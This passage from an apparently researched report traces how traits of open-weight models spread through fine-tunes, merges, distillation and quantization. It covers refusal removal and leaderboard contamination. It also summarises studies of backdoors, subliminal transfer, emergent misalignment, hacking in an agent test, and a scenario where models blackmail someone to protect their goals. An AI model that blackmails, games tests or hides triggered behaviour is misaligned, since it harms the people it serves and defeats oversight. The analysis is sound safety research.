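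When removing refusals lowers accuracy only a little, users need only a slight reason to prefer the modified version. Suppose a user asks both versions general-knowledge questions like those in MMLU, the original refuses some at random, and the modified version refuses none. The modified version gives more correct answers once the original refuses more than about 0.8% of the questions. For questions about popular misconceptions, the original would have to refuse more than about 14%. The original might easily refuse more than 0.8% of a crime novelist's questions, though other users may never be refused that often.

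Hitchhiking is also easier because the loss in general knowledge is less than one point, so people who download a modified model for its size are unlikely to notice it and look for a version with its refusals intact. The worse performance on misconceptions may spread in the same way. It is harder to notice than a refusal, because a user who shares a false belief will see nothing wrong with an answer that confirms it.

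## Case history: model merging and public leaderboards

Hugging Face ranks models by popularity on its hub, but from 2023 to 2025 it also ran a public leaderboard that ranked them by test scores. People making derivative models used the leaderboard to choose which models to build on, and merges of high-scoring models came to fill its top places. This left an unusually clear record of selection among community models, though the selection was for high test scores rather than low refusal rates.

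### The arithmetic of merging

In the simplest kind of merge, each new weight is a weighted average of the parents' weights:

θ = Σ αᵢθᵢ

Here θᵢ is the list of one parent's weights, αᵢ is that parent's share, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, had only two weights, (1.0, 2.0). Its story-writing fine-tune, Larch-Tales, has (1.4, 2.0), and a second fine-tune, for maths, has (1.0, 2.6). Their equal average is (1.2, 2.3), which keeps each maker's change at half its original size.

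Another method, task arithmetic, adds the fine-tunes' differences from their shared base. The differences here are (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6), and adding both to Larch gives (1.4, 2.6), with both changes intact. In general,

θ = θ_base + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ_base)

If the multipliers λᵢ add up to 1, this is the same as the weighted average. The advantage comes from letting them add up to more than 1.

Fine-tunes often change the same weights in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel out when the models are merged. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes a common remedy called TIES. It discards small changes, determines whether the remaining changes to each weight are mostly increases or decreases, and averages only the changes in that direction.

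The parent models in a merge usually need a common ancestor because a network's internal units have no fixed order. Two models trained separately might each learn one unit that responds to verbs and one that responds to numbers, but in opposite positions. Where one model has the weights (5, 0), the other has (0, 5), and the average, (2.5, 2.5), doesn't distinguish verbs from numbers. Fine-tunes of the same model start with their units in the same places and mostly keep them there. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) report in *Arcee's MergeKit* that some methods rearrange one model's units to match another's before averaging, but are not yet widely used. Merging can therefore spread a trait among the fine-tunes of one Llama model, but it can't easily carry the trait from Llama to Qwen. "Frankenmerges", which stack layers from different models without averaging them, are an exception,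 but many produce gibberish.

MergeKit, a toolkit by Goddard and colleagues, made merging easy. It can run on a laptop without a graphics processor, and users describe the merge they want in a short settings file. By 2024 people had used it to merge thousands of models. In one example, the researchers merged a medical model with Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which shares the same base. A plain average of the two beat the better parent by 0.7 to 3.3 points on each of six tests, three medical and three general. A more elaborate merge did worse than the chat model on five of the six. Such uneven results encouraged people to make many merges and keep the one that scored best.

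### How merges reached the top

Hugging Face launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in summer 2023, according to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, an interview with the lead maintainer. Developers had been publishing scores that nobody could reproduce, so Hugging Face gave every model the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the leaderboard had more than two million visitors in ten months. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face tested it for free on spare computing power.

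Akiba and colleagues recall that the most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, were for some time merges made by enthusiasts. By March 2024 merged models dominated the language leaderboard too. In the forum thread *Brainstorming*, a user complained that models made by merging and preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers) held the top ranks at every size, so the leaderboard no longer showed which models were good.

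A participant in another thread, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, said this came about because people merged the highest-scoring models to get a slightly higher score, then merged the results, until some models combined eight or more others. A leaderboard maintainer, replying in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, confirmed that the community adopted a top-ranked model almost at once.

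Models with higher leaderboard scores had more derivatives, which is selection in the sense of the Price equation. But the evidence is testimony and a few dozen traced family trees, and a search found no count of derivatives by leaderboard rank, so the strength of the selection is unknown.

### Contamination through merged ancestors

Many of the high scores were inflated. A model is contaminated if its training data included test questions, which lets it repeat answers instead of working them out. Users discovered that two popular training datasets contained questions from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. A Hugging Face team had published one of them. A model trained on the other was merged into trinity-v1, which was then used to build more high-scoring models. Hugging Face tested models that users had listed, found contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and flagged them.

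Marcoroni-7B-v3 had an even wider influence. It scored about five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from, and one forum participant called such a jump impossible. Its maker deleted it before Hugging Face flagged it, but by then many people had merged it into other models, which stayed on the leaderboard. Users traced one of the best-known merges, Beagle14-7B, back to Marcoroni-7B-v3 through three intermediate models. The maker of Beagle14-7B wrote that he was embarrassed to have accidentally spread contaminated models, and started again from less contaminated ones.

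Ancestry alone does not prove contamination. If each of those four steps had been an equal average with a clean model, only a sixteenth of Marcoroni's changes would have remained. But averaging preserves test answers that both parents have learned, and the high-scoring models that people merged were often closely related.

The scores also look suspicious. A participant in *Brainstorming* compared the original Mistral-7B with the best score any of its fine-tunes had achieved on each test. The gain was 35.3 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, and 30.6 on TruthfulQA, but only 1.1 on MMLU. Some of the maths gain may be genuine, because training on similar problems improves a model's arithmetic.

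The maker of a model called Turdus acknowledged that it was contaminated, but that did not stop the contamination from spreading. *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* lists successive merges built on Turdus. The same thread reports that every model of Turdus's size with a better average score than a close relative of Beagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated.

Selection could spread contamination even when it was hidden, because contamination raised the leaderboard scores that makers used to pick parent models. Most makers did not want contaminated models and did not know they had them. The leaderboard did not measure refusal rates, so a low refusal rate would have spread this way only if it raised scores or happened to be common among high-scoring models.

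Several users preferred the top merges for stories, humour and role-play, and one found the contaminated 7-billion-weight models better than the models of up to 30 billion weights he had used before. Another tester reported that hundreds of small merges outscored much larger models on the leaderboard, though the larger models were clearly better in use. Both may be right, since none of the leaderboard's six tests measured storytelling.

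### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face first hid flagged models, then hid all merges by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 complained that several first-place merges had gone unnoticed as a result. A maintainer replied that nobody could reconstruct the history of merges descended from merges of deleted models. She added that test results often did not carry over to actual use after a few rounds of merging and training.

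Some makers then removed the "merge" tag from their models to stay visible. Hugging Face's *Announcement* introduced automatic flags for untagged merges, and users reported about 40 more that the software had missed. Makers argued over the definition, particularly over whether a merge was still a merge after further training. The maintainers decided that it was, since otherwise a brief round of training would be enough to escape the filter. A later thread, *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, is a complaint about untagged merges in the top 50. This concealment suggests that makers valued a place on the default list.

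In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard. It said that models had caught up with humans on several of the old tests, that some models had trained on the answers, and that some questions had errors. The new top ten had no community merges, but this is weak evidence about merging, because Hugging Face had started with a hand-picked list of models, mostly from companies.

The user burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement on 14 March 2025. He or she gave no specific cause, but argued that having many community leaderboards was more sustainable than relying on one company to test every model. Cost was probably a factor, since Hugging Face had long struggled with the number of submissions. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the project as archived, with over 11,000 models evaluated. In a farewell post, Quazim0t0 credited the leaderboard with encouraging people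 to make better models and fondly remembered reaching 112th place.

The first replacement burtenshaw recommended was Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It has a related weakness, because when a developer tests many versions and publishes the best, that version's score is partly luck. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena maintains that this bias soon disappears as new votes arrive, but promises to mark some scores as provisional. The same bias would have favoured anyone who submitted dozens of merges to Hugging Face.

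### Breeding merges by score

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo replaced the community's trial and error with an automatic search. To build a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, they started with three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, one trained for Japanese and two for maths in English. An evolutionary algorithm then chose how strongly to weight each fine-tune's differences from Mistral-7B and what fraction of those differences to keep.

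In each round, the algorithm built about nine merges, each with different settings, and scored them on 1,069 maths problems. It then drew the next round's settings from around those that did best. After 1,000 trials, or roughly 110 rounds, the researchers kept the highest-scoring merge and tested it on 250 other problems. The table also shows its average score on nine tests of general Japanese.

| Model | Maths in Japanese | General Japanese |
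|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| First maths parent | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Second maths parent | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merge of all three, without search | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Best result from training one parent on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% | 70.5 |

Selecting by score therefore added about 17 points over an ordinary merge of the same parents. The multipliers in the winning merge added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the parents' changes, which a plain average can't do.

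Like the leaderboard, the search selected merges by their scores. But Akiba and colleagues selected on one set of questions and reported results on another, so a merge could not score well simply by fitting the questions used to select it. On the leaderboard, makers picked parents by their scores on public questions, and their merges were then ranked on the same questions. Neither process protected traits that the score didn't measure. Merges selected only for their maths scores may lose their parents' refusals, so a maker who wants to keep refusals has to include them in the score.

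Later work has reduced the computation the search needs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Mergenetic, a 2025 library that makes evolutionary merging accessible to non-specialists. It also describes Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next and needs far fewer trials, especially when the only choice is how much of each parent to use.

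Makers may not have to test every candidate. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted the scores of models on the second version of the leaderboard, using data on up to 2,934 of them. Taking each model's parents and other relatives into account raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by as much as 7 to 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that performance is heritable among derivatives, which selection requires, though the study did not cover refusals.

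### Whether a high rank brings downloads

A high rank clearly led to more derivatives, but its effect on downloads is much less certain. When Hugging Face relaunched the leaderboard in 2024, it noted that the community made little use of many of the 7,500 models it had tested, including some at the top. Several of these had been through more than 20 successive rounds of merging and training. The most used models were generally new base models from large developers. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the ten most downloaded language models on 30 September 2025, and none is a community merge. But this is weak evidence that rank had no effect, since a merge in first place on the leaderboard could have gained thousands of downloads and still fallen far short of the ten.

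A scoring correction in February 2025 could have provided a better test. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions after finding that its software had rejected correct maths answers because of their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places although they had not changed. Researchers could compare downloads before and after the correction for models that rose and models that fell, but a search found no such study. The leaderboard also closed the following month, which leaves little time for an effect to appear.

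Some community leaderboards rate models on their willingness to answer, which no hub list shows. A search found no evidence on whether ranking high on one of these leaderboards brings downloads. A study of this would have to check whether the downloads or the rank came first, because a small leaderboard may test only models that are already well known. In BigHuggyD's *Is it just me*, the maintainer of one community leaderboard says they don't have time to test hundreds of fine-tunes, but offers to test individual models that people recommend. If other leaderboards work this way, popular models are more likely to be ranked at all.

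### How common merging is now

Merges are a small part of the current supply. The 10a Labs census counted 547 merges, 4.4% of its repositories. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found merges to be rarer than other kinds of derivative across Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues found that merges' share of downloads fell between 2023 and 2025.

The 4.4% figure somewhat understates the role of merges, because two-thirds of the repositories in the census were compressed copies. Excluding copies and datasets, merges make up 13.6% of the remaining 4,018 models. Some of the others may also descend from merges, since the census put each repository in a single category and a fine-tune of a merge could count as an original.

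Even so, merging can't be the main way refusal-removed models multiply today. For every merge, the census contains about six originals whose makers weakened refusals directly and about fifteen compressed copies. The merges that Lin and colleagues tested refused about as rarely as their parents, so merging mostly passed on a change that someone had already made. The claim that merge culture spreads traits fits the small Mistral models of 2023 and 2024 much better. Those models shared a base, their makers could merge them within minutes, and everyone could see from a public score which ones to use.

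## Training experiments: which traits pass to descendants

Researchers test which traits descendants keep by measuring a trait in a model, making a derivative from it and measuring the trait again. Users' preferences don't affect the result, so any change between parent and derivative is transmission bias, not selection.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes accidentally weakens its refusals. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over each of three widely used datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to talk about images. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through the company's servers.

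Before and after training, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
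| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ within each model because the researchers used a different system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) with each dataset.

In the Price equation, the three Llama fine-tunes are offspring of one parent. With only one parent, there can be no selection among parents, so the covariance term is zero and the entire average rise of about 15 points is transmission bias.

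Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than refusals in other categories. Harsher training than Meta recommended generally weakened refusals further, but extra passes over the Alpaca dataset did not necessarily do so.

Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by adding examples of refusals to the training data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 refusal examples mixed in, the rate rose to 21.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better (22.1%).

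In experiments on newer models, fine-tuning reduced safety by varying amounts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B after training on grade-school maths problems, and a larger loss after training on harmful data. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers repeated the Dolly experiment and scored harm from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B ended at 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B at 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B at 0.22, all well above where they had started. When the researchers pruned the models before training, by removing some of their weights, the final scores were only 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15. How well a model family keeps refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning may therefore depend partly on how the developer prepares the original release.

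Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that small Llama and Qwen models lost comparatively little safety when trained on ordinary harmless data. They conclude that the loss depends less on whether the data are harmful than on which of the model's habits the training removes. Differences in training settings could also explain part of the disagreement, since those settings strongly affected Qi and colleagues' results.

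If Wang and colleagues are right, the choice of dataset matters a great deal for community fine-tunes. Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, might lose few of its refusals when trained on algebra but many when trained on grim stories, some of which it would have declined to write, even if the person fine-tuning it only wanted better prose.

Models fine-tuned on harmless data seem to inherit their base model's ability to recognise harmful requests, but they lose some of its tendency to refuse them. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activations before and after such training and found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable, although the models had become more inclined to comply with both.

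Lin and colleagues' tests showed that people who deliberately remove a model's refusals eliminate far more of them than fine-tuning does by accident. But the accidental loss could affect many more models, because most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove its refusals.

All these experiments cover a single generation, the usual case on Hugging Face. In longer lineages, the losses might add up or level off after the first generation.

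### Merging in both directions

A merge has several parents, so it can lose a trait that one parent had or gain one from another. Hammoud and colleagues warned in 2024 that a single misaligned parent, meaning one that behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend, can make the merge misaligned too.

Merging an instruction-tuned model with its own base is a simple way to see how fast safe behaviour fades, because the base has had little or no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such merges for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B in a wide range of proportions. As the base's share grew, the merged models became less safe on a test of toxic language, until they scored roughly the same as the base. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

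The researchers argue that these merges add no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. This is reasonable for people looking for an unsafe model, but someone who picks a merge for its prose may expect it to be as careful as its instruction-tuned parent. The argument also doesn't cover merges with a community fine-tune that is less safe than the base.

Merging models by plain averaging often does only limited damage. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small but important set of failures, many of them borderline answers that drifted from the safer parent's without becoming openly toxic. When the researchers constrained the merge to stay close to the safer parent, the merged model's answers stayed close to that parent's too, but it did not copy the parent's blanket refusals to discuss subjects such as protests.

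Testing the parent models does not always predict how a merge will behave. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), researchers planted weaknesses that stayed hidden in each parent but appeared in the merge, which gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time.

Merging can also restore safe behaviour. *SafeMERGE* takes a model that has become less safe during fine-tuning, identifies the layers that have drifted from safe behaviour, and merges only those layers with ones from a safe version. This made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct safer after fine-tuning while keeping them useful for the new task.

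Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues used a simpler method for specialist models in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. They combined the weight changes from specialist training with those from safety training, which produced models that were safer but still useful in their field. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, however, a cautious correction may leave safety problems in place, while an aggressive one often makes a model less fluent and less capable.

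Whether a merged model inherits refusals depends on which parent models its maker picks and how much weight each receives, so selection among parents could raise refusal rates as easily as lower them.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, is a common way to build small, cheap models. It can copy more than the maker intends. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a surprising case they called subliminal learning.

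van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. The teacher is an ordinary model with an added instruction to love, say, pandas. It continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that isn't a properly formatted list. They then train a student on 10,000 of these lists. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never receives the instruction about pandas. A control student trains on lists from a teacher that had no such instruction. Finally, the researchers ask both students to name their favourite animal.

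The student trained on the panda-loving teacher's numbers tends to name pandas more often. The effect can be much larger for people than for animals. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on the control lists, but in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher instructed to love him.

The researchers could not find the preference in the numbers. A simple classifier distinguished one teacher's lists from the control lists with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A hobbyist inspecting such a dataset would presumably notice nothing.

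Qwen also became less likely to refuse questions about politicians after training on numbers from teachers that favored particular politicians. The control student refused about 20% to 25% of these questions. Refusals can apparently weaken as a side effect of training on data that contain no words.

The effect is far from universal. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B, a model from Mistral AI. Even Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by models that preferred those animals. Preferences usually transferred more weakly when the training data was chess moves instead of numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed to transfer more complex views, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans.

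### Why a shared base matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, which presumably also changes its choice of numbers slightly. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which then affects what it writes about animals. In an unrelated model, the same direction would probably represent something else.

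This fits Cloud and colleagues' condition that teacher and student must share a base model. However, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between models with different bases. On a hub, someone who trains Larch on text written by one of Larch's fine-tunes would meet the condition without intending to.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, the usual method of training an adapter. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights.

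Feng and colleagues dispute this, pointing out that Nief and colleagues trained adapters of every size at the same learning rate, although small ones need a higher rate to learn well. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters passed on the preference most strongly. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, versus 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. So the effect doesn't require adapters, but adapters produce it with much less data.

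Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts has held up better. One of their students named wolves about 50% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but only about 13% without it. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the training prompt in place, so their results don't contradict this. On hubs, many hobbyists train adapters, which pass on hidden preferences most readily, but a user who replaces the system prompt may never see the preference.

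Ordinary prose can also carry a hidden preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased text, and the researchers kept only the faithful paraphrases. Student models trained on these paraphrases named dolphins about 19 percentage points more often when the text was unrelated to the preference, and about 18 points more often when the text contradicted it. Removing text that mentions a trait is therefore not enough to stop the trait from spreading.

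### Misalignment, backdoors and unrelated teachers

More serious traits than a love of pandas can spread the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made misaligned teachers from Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion weights, then trained students built from the same models on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too, even when they generated all the text themselves and the teacher only supplied a probability for each word. Transfer was stronger with this method than when students trained on the teacher's answers.

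*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students also acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. In another experiment, students picked up a tendency to hack in a test where models act as agents. Both results depended on the exact set-up, so they show that such transfer is possible, but not that it is common.

A shared base matters less when the student learns from ordinary conversation. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy describes experiments on traits passing between model families from different developers. In one scenario, a model can blackmail someone to protect its goals. A Gemma model chose blackmail nearly every time. Training an Nvidia model on 20,000 of Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% of runs to about 26%. A Qwen base model trained on answers from the same Gemma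 model almost never chose blackmail.

Conmy also trained a small Llama model on answers from a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The share of such facts that the Llama model denied rose from about 1% to about 35%, even though a filter had removed the very few training answers that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. These are one researcher's informal experiments, and he says he cared more about making them easy to build on than about presenting the findings clearly.

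Replacing suspicious data reduced unwanted behavior more than deleting it did. When Conmy deleted the 4% of prompts that involved role-play, the blackmail rate stayed at 26%. When he kept those prompts but used another model's answers to them, it fell to about 9%. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers cut the Llama model's denials to about 5%. Feng and colleagues cite work suggesting that, unlike transfer through numbers, transfer between model families comes from subtle traces of meaning in the text.

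Training data can pass traits between models that Hugging Face does not list as related. The hub would record Conmy's student as a descendant of Llama, with no link to the Qwen model whose answers it was trained on. If makers tend to choose popular models as teachers, popularity could spread traits along paths that the hub's records don't show.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code and found that it also gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Askin and colleagues cite examples of such models endorsing AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. They add that later studies have consistently found the effect in models of different families and sizes, including after training on bad medical or financial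 advice.

To learn where misalignment spreads, Askin and colleagues built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one dataset at a time, then tested it on all 12. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

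A model that had learned to tutor badly in one subject usually tutored badly in the others too, but its behaviour on other tasks changed less. A storytelling fine-tune that picks up bad habits might therefore show them in stories on any subject, while a user who only asks it for summaries would see few of them.

This also makes a single rate for open-weight models misleading. A question about a risky investment leaves far more room for harmful advice than a request to summarise a page of mathematics. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict a model's alignment on particular questions from its internal activations before the narrow training, which suggests that the parent model influences where the problem appears.

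These experiments used data full of bad answers. It is unknown how many makers of community fine-tunes train on such data, so the results are of little help in estimating how common emergent misalignment is on hubs.

Even if misalignment is common, a misaligned model's descendants may not keep it. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on good answers from almost any of the 12 datasets, the rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero, whichever dataset had caused the misalignment. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a misaligned model on ordinary, well-written examples might therefore remove the misalignment without knowing it was there.

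Ordinary helpful examples tend to weaken refusals, and in Qi and colleagues' experiments, even adding examples of refusals did not fully restore them. Several generations of ordinary fine-tuning would therefore probably reduce refusals and remove most misalignment.

### Inheritance by route

The evidence is weakest for quantization. The compressed copies that Lin and colleagues tested refused about as rarely as their parent models, but most of those parents had already lost their refusals, so the test is a poor measure of whether compression preserves intact refusals.

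The table summarises what happened to each trait. A dash means that none of these experiments tested the combination.

| Trait | Fine-tuning | Merging | Distillation | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Weakened, even by harmless data | Weakened by a less safe parent, partly or largely restored by a safer one | Weakened in one test, on questions about politicians | — |
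| Having lost refusals | Partly reversed by adding refusals | Mostly inherited | — | Inherited |
| Recognising harmful requests | Inherited | — | — | — |
| Hazardous knowledge | — | Inherited | — | — |
| Broad misalignment | Mostly lost after training on good answers | Inherited in some merges | Inherited, even through harmless prompts | — |
| Simple preferences | — | — | Inherited in some models, mainly with a shared base | — |
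| Hidden backdoor | — | — | Inherited in one set-up | — |

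## Agentic behaviour: popularity records and experiments

Many makers now fine-tune models to act with less human direction, usually to work as coding agents. If users prefer such models, these fine-tunes should get more downloads, likes and derivatives than their siblings, the other derivatives of the same base. A search found no study that makes this comparison. Even the broad comparison by Wu and colleagues left out agentic behaviour. The evidence that popularity favours agentic derivatives is therefore indirect.

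### What download records show

*Four weeks of open weights* (2026) uses Hugging Face's own data on 15 notable releases from 16 June to 14 July 2026. One of them, a coding agent called Ornith-1.0-35B, had about 27% of the group's downloads in 30 days (1.14 million of 4.3 million) but less than 4% of the group's likes (about 400 of 11,200). The average release had about 7% of each.

These releases range from a speech model with 556 million weights to a 952-billion-weight model that handles several kinds of media, so differences in size and purpose could explain the gap in downloads. Companies that load a coding model on many servers could also raise its download count without adding any likes.

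Totals for the whole hub are even less useful. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's August report, models with fewer than 1 billion weights took 83% of all-time downloads, and no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Models that small are rarely capable enough to work as agents. The all-time ranking would therefore include few or no agentic models, and a reader might wrongly conclude that users don't want them.

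Hugging Face reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use its hub to search for models, build datasets and train models. If someone asks an agent to find a small model for sorting email, the agent may pick one without the user seeing the other options, and the download still adds to the model's download count. It is unclear which models agents tend to pick.

### A study of matched siblings

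A proper test would compare pairs of fine-tunes of the same base model, published within a few weeks of each other, in the same sizes and formats, by makers with similar followings. One fine-tune in each pair would be trained for agent work and the other for something else, such as better prose.

The researchers would run both models on the same tasks with the same agent software, because a tag like "agentic" only records what the maker intended. They would need to score competence and independence separately, or they couldn't distinguish a preference for independent models from a preference for competent ones. Competence is the share of tasks a model finishes. They could measure independence by how many steps the model takes before asking its user a question, and by any actions it takes that nobody requested.

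They would then follow each pair's weekly downloads and new derivatives for perhaps a year. The weekly download data from Longpre and colleagues stop in August 2025, so they don't cover the agentic fine-tunes of 2026. *The ATOM Report* traces derivatives through the tag that names a model's parent. It leaves out derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads and copies re-uploaded for local runtimes. Those rules are sensible for measuring adoption, but a study of selection has to keep the siblings that failed, which the first rule would discard. It should also count the downloads of compressed copies, which many hobbyists run, toward the fine-tunes they came from.

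Finding enough pairs may be the hardest requirement to meet. If users copy each other as strongly as in the earlier example with two versions of Larch, detecting a slight preference would take roughly 80 pairs, each from a different model family, and there may not be that many suitable families.

### Fine-tunes trained on Claude's outputs

Several community fine-tunes from 2026 imitate Claude, Anthropic's family of closed models. One maker, Jackrong, describes training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6 to produce *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled*. In the model card, Jackrong advertises greatly improved "autonomy and stability" and cites a user's test in which the model worked as a coding agent for more than nine minutes without human help, reading the results of its actions and correcting its errors, whereas the original often stalled.

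*Hugging Face Trending Models Digest 2026-04-04* (2026), an automatically generated summary, put this fine-tune first on the trending list. It also noted refusal-removed fine-tunes with nearly 1.4 million combined downloads, so models advertised for either trait could be popular that week.

But Jackrong changed several things at once. According to the card, the official model crashed when coding agents sent it a certain kind of message, because its template (a file that formats messages for the model) didn't support them. The fine-tune came with a corrected template and kept the model's thinking mode switched on. With 4-bit weights, it fitted in about 16.5 gigabytes of graphics memory. Someone who downloaded it for agent work may only have wanted a version of Qwen that didn't crash, which a corrected template could have provided without any training. The training data may have contributed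 little to the nine-minute run, since the card describes the data as reasoning examples and doesn't mention recordings of tool use.

The advertised trait alone also can't make a model popular. Another account's repository reproduces Jackrong's model card, but it had three downloads in a month. Jackrong's model was presumably more popular because of its maker's name and because it came first.

Later fine-tunes target agentic behaviour more directly. Featherless' *Qwopus3.5-4B-Coder-Fable5-v1* (2026) describes a model from June that another maker built on one of Jackrong's coding models. The maker trained it on records of Claude Fable 5 working as a coding agent, opening files, running commands and fixing bugs. This is the kind of reproduction that selection needs, because a maker chose a community coding fine-tune as the parent and trained it to be more agentic. However, this is only one case,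 and the hosting company's page lists hardly any use of the child model.

Training of this sort can greatly improve performance. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen-3 32B on records of successful coding work raised its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to 59.4%, well above the original's. Wanting more finished work is reason enough for a user to choose a more agentic fine-tune like this over the original.

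### Tool use on self-hosted models

Download counts don't show what people do with a model afterwards, but internet scans give a partial view. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, the local runtime, and would answer requests from anyone online (The Hacker News, January 2026).

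Just over 48% of these computers advertised tool calling, the ability to pass commands to other software. Ollama reports tool calling whenever an installed model supports it, so the figure would include computers used only for chat and does not measure how many people run agents. It also is not evidence that users prefer agentic derivatives, because the official releases of popular model families often support tools already.

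The sample is also unusual because Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan found only computers whose owners had changed that setting, perhaps by mistake. More than a third of the computers appeared only once in 293 days.

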